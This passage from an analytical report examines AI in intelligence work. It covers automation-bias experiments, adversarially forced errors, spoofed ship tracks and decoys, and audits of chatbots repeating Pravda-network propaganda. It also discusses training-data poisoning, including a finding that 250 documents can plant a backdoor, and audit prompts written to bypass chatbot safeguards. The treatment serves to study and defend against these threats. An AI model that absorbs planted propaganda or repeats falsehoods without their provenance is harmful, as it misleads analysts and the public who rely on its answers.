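The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having completed its testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The label carried no information in the experiment, since the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary work, where a tool's test record is good evidence of how often it fails. Analysts would be in a similar position to the cadets if an opponent learned to fool a thoroughly tested system, because the system's test record would no longer apply.

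Analysts might do better or worse than cadets. They have more experience and usually more than ten seconds to decide, but experience doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

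The aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Every participant had to classify every aircraft, so nobody could skip one for that reason. An analyst whose software sets aside most of her intercepts faces that risk constantly. In a study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues (1998), experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

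### Israeli personnel and targeting decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found nearly the opposite tendency among serving military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

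*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from the system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for often assuming such bias without testing for it, but also calls this "a single study with clear limitations".

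The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer advice from a machine to advice from a colleague. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, which depends on how accurate the advice is. If 60 per cent of a system's recommendations are sound, officers who approve 80 per cent of them are trusting it too much, even if they would have approved 90 per cent from a human source.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants often followed the algorithm. The Israeli personnel were warier, perhaps because approving an attack that may kill civilians feels graver than naming an aircraft in a survey. Most intelligence processing is closer to the survey. An analyst who accepts "tank, 94 per cent" on her two-hundredth photograph of the day is not approving an attack, though her label may later support one. Caution at the moment of decision may come too late to catch a mistake made in processing.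 Experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre also focused on the final decision, giving participants a simple choice of whether to shoot.

These tests also leave out the pressure of volume, because participants do not have dozens of other cases waiting. To show how fast AI can produce targets, Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred in a year with a system that generates fifty a day. That is more than 180 times as many, so an office that checked each one with the same staff would have less than a hundredth of the time for it.

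Volunteers in experiments also do not work under a commander's rules. Early press reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to review suspects identified by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, testing the operators for automation bias would miss the most important decision, which was the commanders' choice of what confidence levels to accept.

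### Advice from language models

People may be far more likely to follow an AI assistant that answers their questions. Shimabukuro (2026) summarises experiments by Shaw and Nave in which an assistant sometimes gave faulty answers. Participants overrode only 20.0 per cent of the faulty answers. When the researchers offered money for correct answers, the override rate rose to 42.3 per cent. Even with payment and feedback, participants' accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

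These figures are second-hand, from an article whose author credits an AI model with assistance, so they should be read with some caution. If they are accurate, Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants let 80 per cent of the faulty answers stand, a much higher rate than in the aircraft task, where the public followed wrong advice 18 per cent of the time.

Differences in the questions may account for some of this. Another likely cause is that Horowitz and Kahn made people answer before they saw any advice, so accepting it meant admitting a mistake. People who ask an assistant first have no answer of their own to defend. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers", which would help draft key judgements, may put analysts in this more vulnerable position if the analysts don't have to form a view before they see the draft.

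Participants also differed widely. They were 64 per cent less likely to resist a faulty answer for each standard deviation (a common measure of how far people differ from the average) by which their trust in AI was higher. People who enjoy hard thinking overrode the assistant more, as did those who scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning. The first group also used it less. Intelligence services select for both qualities, which is a reason to expect analysts to do somewhat better than the average participant.

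Hardly any experiments have tested whether professionals can recognise text that an opponent has planted. Ranade and colleagues (2021) showed ten specialists a mix of real reports on computer threats and fakes written by GPT-2, a language model. The specialists, who included professional threat hunters (people who search networks for intruders), were about as likely to accept the fakes as the real reports. Ten people are too few for a reliable rate. Newer models write much more convincingly than GPT-2, so the fakes would probably be harder to spot today.

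Palmieri and colleagues found the same gap in their review of AI for open-source intelligence. Researchers had concentrated on collection and analysis and neglected verification and decision support, and few studies included evaluation by human analysts. The review recommends using language models to help collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for checking it. This division of work is sensible, but analysts may still miss errors, as the participants who accepted faulty answers did.

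### Remedies that researchers have tested

The experiment closest to intelligence analysis is part of a doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence. In it, 156 participants worked on tasks based on signals, imagery and open sources. The experiment compared a control group with three ways of countering automation bias: adversarial questioning (challenging the machine's conclusion), generating alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability.

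Adversarial questioning worked best, raising the accuracy of decisions by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the material was ambiguous. The effect is unusually large for this kind of research, and if the groups were equal in size, each had only 39 people. A repeat with working analysts might well find a smaller effect. The result is still encouraging, because a planted clue is most useful to an opponent when the material is ambiguous, and asking "what if the machine is wrong?" takes little more than time.

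The dissertation also reports 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts working alone detected 46 per cent of the attacks and the AI alone detected 39 per cent, but together they detected 71 per cent. If the two had missed attacks independently, the combined rate would have been about 67 per cent. The analysts and the AI therefore detected largely different attacks, which is the best argument for keeping both. The benefit would shrink if the analysts began waiting for the AI's alarm before looking.

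Explanations have a more mixed record. In the Israeli study they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

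A system that explains its conclusion by listing three sources will list them just as clearly when an opponent has forged all three. The list then makes the deception more persuasive, unless it includes each source's provenance and the analyst checks it.

Payment and feedback roughly doubled resistance to faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. An intelligence service seldom gets prompt feedback on its judgements, but it could give analysts feedback on practice cases with known answers, as the aircraft experiment did. The skill they gain in practice may not carry over to real reports.

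On-screen warnings are a popular remedy, but there is little evidence about how well they work outside the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues (2024) describe Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars to make the alerts in its driver-assistance software more prominent, after investigators had linked drivers' misuse of the software to fatal crashes. Owners received written notes that were easy to ignore. The effect was still unclear when the US road-safety agency opened a new investigation the following April.

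The same study recommends qualification standards for users, though its evidence comes from case studies rather than trials. It also cites research finding that drivers who start with a capable automated system tend to carry their trust over to other systems, which may be weaker. An analyst who has relied for years on an excellent translation tool may likewise trust a new summarising tool too much. This is a reason to qualify staff on each tool separately.

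A remedy may also need retesting whenever the service changes its model. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), whose "CIA" stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability, draws on an experiment in which some interventions made 151 people less susceptible to manipulation through AI. A companion study applied identical defences to seven AI systems. They mostly helped, but their effects ranged from cutting a system's vulnerability by 96 per cent to raising it by 135 per cent.

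### Errors that an opponent chooses

An average error rate does not show whether errors are random or caused by an attack. Suppose a system mislabels a random 2 per cent of images, and analysts follow wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time, the rate Kahn and colleagues estimated for the public. Out of 10,000 images, the system mislabels 200, and analysts accept about 36 of those errors. The chance that analysts accept a wrong label on any one image is therefore about 0.4 per cent, and most of the 36 mistakes will concern something unimportant.

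If an opponent needs only one image misread, the one that shows its armoured brigade leaving the yard, and knows how to force the error, the system is certain to be wrong about that image. The risk of a false report is then 18.2 per cent, fifty times the risk without interference. With analysts as careful as the cadets, the risk would be about 0.2 per cent without interference and 8.3 per cent with it. More careful analysts cut both risks by more than half, but the ratio is still fifty because it depends only on the system's 2 per cent error rate.

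The attack can be dangerous even if it usually fails. If it works one time in ten, the risk for the crucial image would be 1.8 per cent, about five times the ordinary rate. If it works one time in fifty, the risk would about equal the ordinary rate.

Improving the system's ordinary accuracy does not solve this problem. If the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the ordinary risk falls to about 0.1 per cent, but the risk from a forced error remains 18.2 per cent. The risk from a forced error could also rise, since people tend to miss more errors when an aid is consistently accurate. If analysts came to accept 30 per cent of wrong labels, the opponent's chance of success would rise by nearly two thirds. Managers would still see a better record, because the ordinary risk, at 0.15 per cent, would be lower than before the improvement.

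A second analyst who checks the image independently would reduce the forced risk to 3.3 per cent (18.2 per cent of 18.2 per cent). But two people who see the same label on the same picture are unlikely to judge it fully independently, so the real figure would lie between 3.3 and 18.2 per cent.

The 18.2 per cent figure could be too high or too low for analysts. They have more time than the participants did and can consult colleagues. However, the participants could always find the right answer in the picture, whereas a good decoy also deceives the analyst. The figure also does not apply to an attack that hides a vehicle from the software, because the analyst then gets no wrong advice to question.

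### What people report about their own trust

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and can reach people who don't have time to take part in one. Kahn and colleagues measured both their participants' attitudes and their behaviour, so the two can be compared. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even though they scored slightly higher on a general index of trust in AI, averaging 0.61 against the public's 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

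Narrower questions were more informative than the general index, in which the cadets' enthusiasm and caution largely cancelled out. The researchers subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. For the claim that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, the public scored +27 and the cadets −7. The cadets were also more worried that AI is dangerous, by 36 to 16, though more of them found it exciting. A service surveying its analysts should therefore ask how often they think a particular tool is wrong, and compare their answers with the tool's actual error rate.

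Other surveys of the US military had similar results. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of cadets' attitudes by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), and an experiment by Lushenko (2025) in which members of the military judged hypothetical AI systems with varying features. They report that some of these groups trusted AI in theory, but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such answers show which rules officers would support, but they are weaker evidence of how the same officers would act late at night with many alerts waiting, because people who over-rely on a tool usually don't notice that they are doing it.

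An intelligence service could measure how far its analysts rely on a tool by planting known errors in the tool's output and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert false images of weapons into baggage X-rays. The method also works for errors of omission, such as a real tank left unmarked.

The dissertation that tested adversarial questioning also examined 30 government oversight documents and found that only two explicitly addressed automation bias. The others could still have demanded independent checks without using the term. But inspectors who don't ask how often analysts overrule their software are unlikely to find out.

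## False data observed in the field

In the experiments on advice, the researchers supplied the bad advice themselves. Evidence on whether opponents do this in practice has to come from people who watch real sources, such as ship trackers, weapons inspectors, fact-checkers and chatbot auditors. They usually catch a fake by comparing it with something the opponent did not control.

Public evidence about false data bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that false data is common in the sources intelligence services collect, that AI systems take it in and repeat it, and that a service reached a wrong judgement because of it. Each claim is stronger than the one before and has much less evidence to support it.

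### Ships that were somewhere else

Large ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their name, position and course so that other ships can avoid them. Websites collect these broadcasts and plot them on public maps. The system has no built-in way to confirm that a message is genuine.

On the night of 18 June 2021, ship-tracking maps showed two NATO warships, the British HMS Defender and the Dutch HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst writing for USNI News, reported that live webcams in Odesa showed both ships still in port. The automated tracking software was misled in the narrow sense that it plotted false messages as real. No government is known to have acted on the false track, and nobody has publicly proved who sent the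 messages.

A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew knowing. In satellite-navigation spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong location. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the Washington research group C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. Ships at sea reported positions at airports, which was one sign of spoofing. Some of the interference coincided with the Russian president's movements, which suggests that it was meant to keep drones away. If so, the false shipping data was a side effect, and an analyst who assumed that someone was hiding a cargo would have misread it.

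### Decoy tanks and wooden rocket launchers

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks and guns. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 120 tanks and later revised this to 93. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000) reported that a US Air Force team searching the ground found only 14 wrecks.

The search was a good check on the pilots' claims, but the gap between the two counts does not measure how well the decoys worked, because Serbian crews could have towed wrecks away, and pilots flying at high altitude could have counted one tank twice or mistaken a lorry for a tank.

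Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The claim comes from the side that used the decoys and had an interest in publicizing their success. An American diplomat offered some indirect support, noting that Russia claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent. No public evidence suggests that image-recognition software chose the targets. The Kosovo and HIMARS cases therefore show decoys fooling armed forces, but they don't show that a trained model made those forces easier to fool.

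### Pictures with the wrong date

After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite pictures that supposedly showed a Ukrainian missile launcher missing from its base on the day of the crash. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, compared the vegetation and soil marks in them with dated commercial images and concluded in 2015 that the pictures were weeks older than the ministry claimed. Bellingcat also reported signs of digital editing, but image forensics specialists criticised its detection method.

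The comparison of dates is the stronger evidence. It also shows a limit of automated checks, because software that looks for signs of artificial generation will pass an authentic photograph with a false date. To catch the false date, the service would need the photograph's provenance or a second picture of the same place.

AI has made video much cheaper to fabricate. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated clip of a wrecked airport circulated on X, and users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it. This is a clear case of an automated system repeating a fabrication, but the people it misled were members of the public. Intelligence analysts can use satellites and intercepts to check an airport's condition.

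### The Pravda network

Researchers have far more evidence of false data in web text, because they can put the same questions to public chatbots and count the answers. Much of this research concerns the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat.

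The network publishes almost nothing of its own. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it had about 150 sites, which republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of the sites were in Russian and had addresses that referred to regions of Ukraine. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the network had nearly 300 active sites and published 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day, up from 3.6 million articles the year before.

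That is far more articles than any readership could explain. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be intended for machines. They used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with propaganda so that large language models will learn or retrieve it. They wrote of "potential intent", and the volume of articles alone supports little more than that.

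John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, boasted to Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote him in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* and argue that their audit of ten chatbots validated his claim. They work for NewsGuard, which rates news sites and keeps a proprietary database of false claims.

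According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no real response in 18.22 per cent. The auditors tested 15 false claims. The percentages are consistent with a total of 450 answers, of which 151 repeated a claim and 217 debunked one. That total would mean three questions about each claim to each chatbot.

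### Why a second study found so little

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, and only four of those did so to support a falsehood.

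The auditors asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard tests each false claim by posing as three types of user. An "innocent" user asks whether the claim is true, a "leading" user assumes that it is and asks for details, and a "malign" user tries to get the chatbot to write propaganda, sometimes by including instructions meant to bypass its safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and required a yes or no answer followed by an explanation.

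Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 5 per cent of its answers to innocent questions, 25 per cent to leading ones and 70 per cent to malign ones. An audit that averaged all three would report 33 per cent, while an audit of innocent questions alone would report 5 per cent for the same chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting as disinformation some answers that had flagged a claim, and of publishing neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for coding answers. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of the gap comes from the malign questions.

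How often answers cited Pravda also varied with the subject of the question. Three of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in Sumy. None of the 96 answers to the well-known questions cited Pravda, compared with 9 per cent of answers to NewsGuard's questions and 12.5 per cent of answers to the obscure ones.

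The four chatbots also differed in how often they cited Pravda, which the average does not show. Copilot cited it 28 times, Grok six times, and ChatGPT and Gemini never. All of Copilot's citations came in its 80 answers to NewsGuard's questions and the obscure ones, a rate of 35 per cent. Anyone who relied on Copilot that week for obscure questions about the war would have encountered the network often, though usually with some warning attached.

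Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users seldom see such material, which seems right, but the finding is less reassuring for intelligence analysts. Their work requires them to ask narrow questions about poorly covered subjects. A defence ministry would want to know, for example, whether a missile killed generals in Sumy. Analysts also often start from a hypothesis, which makes their questions resemble NewsGuard's leading ones.

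### Grooming or a gap

The Harvard study attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable material is scarce, so a search turns up whatever else exists. It argues that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only where nobody else had written much. The network also translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, which is not how someone would fill carefully chosen gaps.

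This is a good argument against the claim that the network has captured chatbots generally. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the network has any effect, because a void produces a false answer only if someone has put a falsehood into it, and a publisher of 17,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that an opponent could target a void or create one, and an article in Lawfare treats voids and deliberate grooming as two sources of chatbot errors, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest.

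Citations are also an imperfect test of grooming, because a model that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to a source. Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Those errors could have come from training data or other websites, or Gemini could have made them up, a possibility that Alyukov and colleagues concede they cannot fully rule out.

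The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is a few hundred bad sites, a company can block them, though Microsoft's experience suggests that this only partly works. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. If the problem is a lack of reliable material on a subject, someone has to publish some. An intelligence service can fill some of these gaps from its own secret reporting, but only for tools that have access to it.

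### Measurements from 2026

Results from newer audits mostly fall between the two 2025 results. The audits differ in the claims tested, the questions used and the definition of failure, so the table does not show a trend.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | Pravda claims, ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
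| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, Claude only | 15% for innocent and leading questions, 20% for malign ones |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet, five models | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate |

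The January figure, from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), covers controversial news in general rather than the Pravda network. The Claude figures are based on very few answers, since 15 per cent is three out of 20. In the same audit, Marchl and colleagues tested ten pro-Iranian claims, several of them about the 2026 war. Claude repeated false information in four of 20 answers to ordinary questions and none of the ten answers to malign ones. So malign wording does not always raise the rate, and it may not explain the whole gap between the 2025 studies.

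NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful of these audits because it compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each claim, but no malign ones, and entered them into both. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. An analyst who switches from a chatbot to a search engine may therefore see more unchallenged propaganda.

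NPR counted muddled answers as failures to debunk. Meta's chatbot was asked about a story, falsely attributed to the French magazine Le Point, that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It treated the report as real and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A patient reader might have caught the problem, but a tool that condensed the answer to two sentences would probably have dropped the caveat.

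*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), a Euronews article, describes a Demos study that tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. About 52 per cent of answers rejected the claims in some way. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned outlet was behind it. An analyst given such an answer loses the information's provenance, even if every sentence is accurate.

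OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model through its developer interface instead of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These are fair objections to conclusions about the public. They apply less to government agencies, which may well build their own tools on the developer versions.

The companies' choices can also change the rate without making a model worse at telling true claims from false ones. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that NewsGuard's average rate of false claims rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year. Sadeghi attributed this to chatbots that had stopped refusing questions and started searching the web. In NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda claims, the chatbots did not answer 82 questions. If they had answered them, and had repeated and debunked claims in the same proportion as in their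 other answers, their rate of repetition would have risen from 34 to 41 per cent.

The language of the question also matters, and NPR's questions were all in English. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, queried four open models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about contested claims from the war. Developers had adapted the models from a common base for different language communities. The training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question mattered more than where a model came from. An English-language audit may not apply when analysts, such as regional specialists, question a model in their target's language.

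### From the web into the model

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about whether propaganda has entered the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, DFRLab, looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concluded that training data "has already been compromised".

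DFRLab's tests show that articles can be in the Common Crawl archive without ending up in a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 story about American "biolabs" in Ukraine by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. But it could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. A Chinese-linked network failed to get its articles into the model because its pages loaded their text with code that the archive's crawler does not run, so the archive had stored the pages without the text. DFRLab could not test Pravda properly because most of its articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

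DFRLab cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Those documents taught a model to react to a rare trigger that no other text explained differently. Propaganda about a famous battle appears alongside thousands of honest reports on it, so the comparison makes 40,000 sound more alarming than it should. The worry is more reasonable for obscure subjects, which have fewer honest reports.

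Developers can filter out known disinformation sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a team that excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects, which leaves the state's view over-represented even after those sites are removed, so the team also filtered Russian-language pages by topic.

A list of known propaganda sites cannot keep up with new ones, which cost almost nothing to make. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 propaganda sites and found that 50 had published fragments of the instructions given to a language model, such as "Talk About Putin Positively". The study used another language model to find these fragments, so the count could be somewhat off. A more careful operator would also remove them before publishing.

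### Admiral Bradley's warning

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned at a Honolulu symposium in August 2026 that opponents with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, which could make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. His own staff had played tricks on him with AI fakes that he thought an outsider could not have spotted, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*.

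This is testimony, and Bradley's concern deserves weight because he sees classified reporting that outside researchers do not. But in Defense One's account, he did not say how many deceptions there had been or name an assessment that one had corrupted. Staff pranks show that a fake can look convincing to a busy man, but they are not evidence that an enemy has got one past the checks on an intelligence report. He described attacks by AI agents on military data as a future threat. He also credited faster fusion of intelligence with helping to rescue a downed F-15 pilot in April, so he does not appear to have been arguing for less AI.

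### What the public record leaves out

Public evidence firmly establishes that false data is common and that AI systems ingest some of it, at least in the case of public chatbots and, in DFRLab's tests, one open model. Nobody can say what share of an intelligence service's intake is false, and none of the audits examined a service's own tools. No public case shows a service reaching a wrong judgement because an AI system had absorbed planted data. The closest cases are Kosovo and the wooden launchers, where the decoys fooled people rather than AI systems.

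The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such deceptions have not happened. Intelligence services cannot report deceptions they never discover, and they usually classify the ones they do. Researchers can also only catch fakes that somebody is looking for. A former State Department official told Defense One that the US government had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence, and that officials now saw raising the subject as bad for their careers. If that is right, the number of recorded deceptions could fall while the actual number rises.

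The audits have a similar limitation, which probably makes chatbots look safer than they are. NewsGuard supplied a fact-check for every claim in NPR's test, whereas an opponent's new lie about a troop movement would not have one yet. The chatbots could also search the web, where they may have found articles debunking the claims. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools get more wrong when reliable sources are sparse, and that fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve their answers.

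Other biases make the threat look bigger than it is. Propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, and Dougan's boast to Russian officials may be an example. Companies that track falsehoods benefit when the problem looks serious. Publicity can also help the propagandists. Marc Faddoul, director of AI Forensics, a Paris group that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda sites might raise their search rankings by linking to them.

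### The cost of suspecting everything

A US counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI-made deception would make every source of information increasingly suspect. Such distrust might be as useful to an opponent as a successful deception, because analysts who believe nothing also disregard accurate information.

Suppose a service collects 1,000 videos from a war and 100 are fake. Its detection software flags 80 of the fakes, but also 135 of the 900 genuine videos. If analysts discard everything flagged, the share of fakes in what remains falls from 10 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. But they also discard more genuine videos than fakes, and one of those 135 may be the only film of a brigade leaving its base. They would do better to treat a flag as a reason to look for a second source, though this takes time they may not have.

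An opponent can deliberately use up analysts' time. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. The campaign could work even if nobody believed the stories, as long as analysts spent time checking them.

A false track placed HMS Defender off Sevastopol while the ship was in Odesa. Four days later, Defender did sail through Russian-claimed waters off Crimea. An analyst who had responded to the false track by ignoring reports of Defender near Crimea would have dismissed a true one.

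## The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

At 6:29 a.m. on Saturday 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, began firing thousands of rockets at Israel and sent fighters across the border. The Israeli military later counted about 5,500 infiltrators and 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

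The intelligence failure is relevant here because Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence and cyber unit, had spent years making AI central to its work. Two commentators blamed the software within three days of the attack.

The military released summaries of its inquiries in February 2025. Most of the other evidence comes from journalists, who obtained internal documents and interviewed officials, many of them unnamed. Hanauer and Connell (2024) reconstructed the events in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, written for an American defence research institute, but relied heavily on those press reports. Israel had still not held a formal state inquiry when Jones and Pinfold (2025) described their findings in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* as "only partial".

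### The plan and the warnings

Before the attack, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's 40-page plan, which the Israeli military code-named "Jericho Wall". The plan, which Hamas followed closely, was to attack on a Sabbath or a Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then storm military bases and kibbutzim (communal villages).

Sources disagree about when Israel obtained Hamas's attack plan. JNS gives 2022, while Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, also reporting on the military's inquiry, gives 2018. They may be referring to different versions. Either way, Israeli intelligence had more than a year to study the plan.

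Senior officers learned of the plan but thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. According to Hanauer and Connell, the heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, received a briefing in May 2022. That July, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division told senior officers that such an invasion was the "gravest threat" to Israel's defences. Yet Ynet reports that Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff at the time of the attack, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war. A former commander of Unit 8200 says that his successor did not know of it either, although the unit had obtained it. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that anyone had told the political leaders.

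In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as Sergeant V, reported that several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week to seize kibbutzim. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary" to him. Shortly before the attack she wrote again, warning that the Jericho Wall plan no longer existed only on paper. She sent her warnings by email, and they did not get past mid-level officers.

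Unit 8200 also produced a report called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training" a few weeks before the attack. Harding (2024), in *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*, notes that it described drills for capturing a military post and included an estimate that Hamas would take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior staff say they flagged the report and senior officers ignored them. Military sources say the unit drew no clear conclusions and did not send the report to the top leadership. An officer in the Gaza Division found it on 1 October and recognised its importance, but discussed it only with other junior staff. Each side has an interest in its own version, but neither disputes that the unit had the information.

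Border observers, most of them young female conscripts who watched camera feeds from Gaza, had seen much the same thing. They reported daily drone flights, attacks on a mock-up of an Israeli tank, and men studying the fence with maps. Superiors told one observer that the people at the fence were farmers. A commander reportedly threatened another observer with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

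Warnings also came from outside the military. A source in Gaza told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, about a week before it did. Managers considered the source credible but did not pass the report up, reasoning that more intelligence would arrive if the attack were close. Israeli newspapers reported that Egypt's intelligence chief had called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in late September to warn of "a terrible operation". The chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee confirmed that Egypt had warned Israel.

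These warnings were easier to miss at the time than they look in a list. According to Ynet, Hamas had planned to attack during the autumn holidays of 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times to improve the Nukhba's readiness. An analyst who had correctly identified either plan would have looked wrong when nothing happened, and might have found it harder to get others to listen in October.

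### The last night

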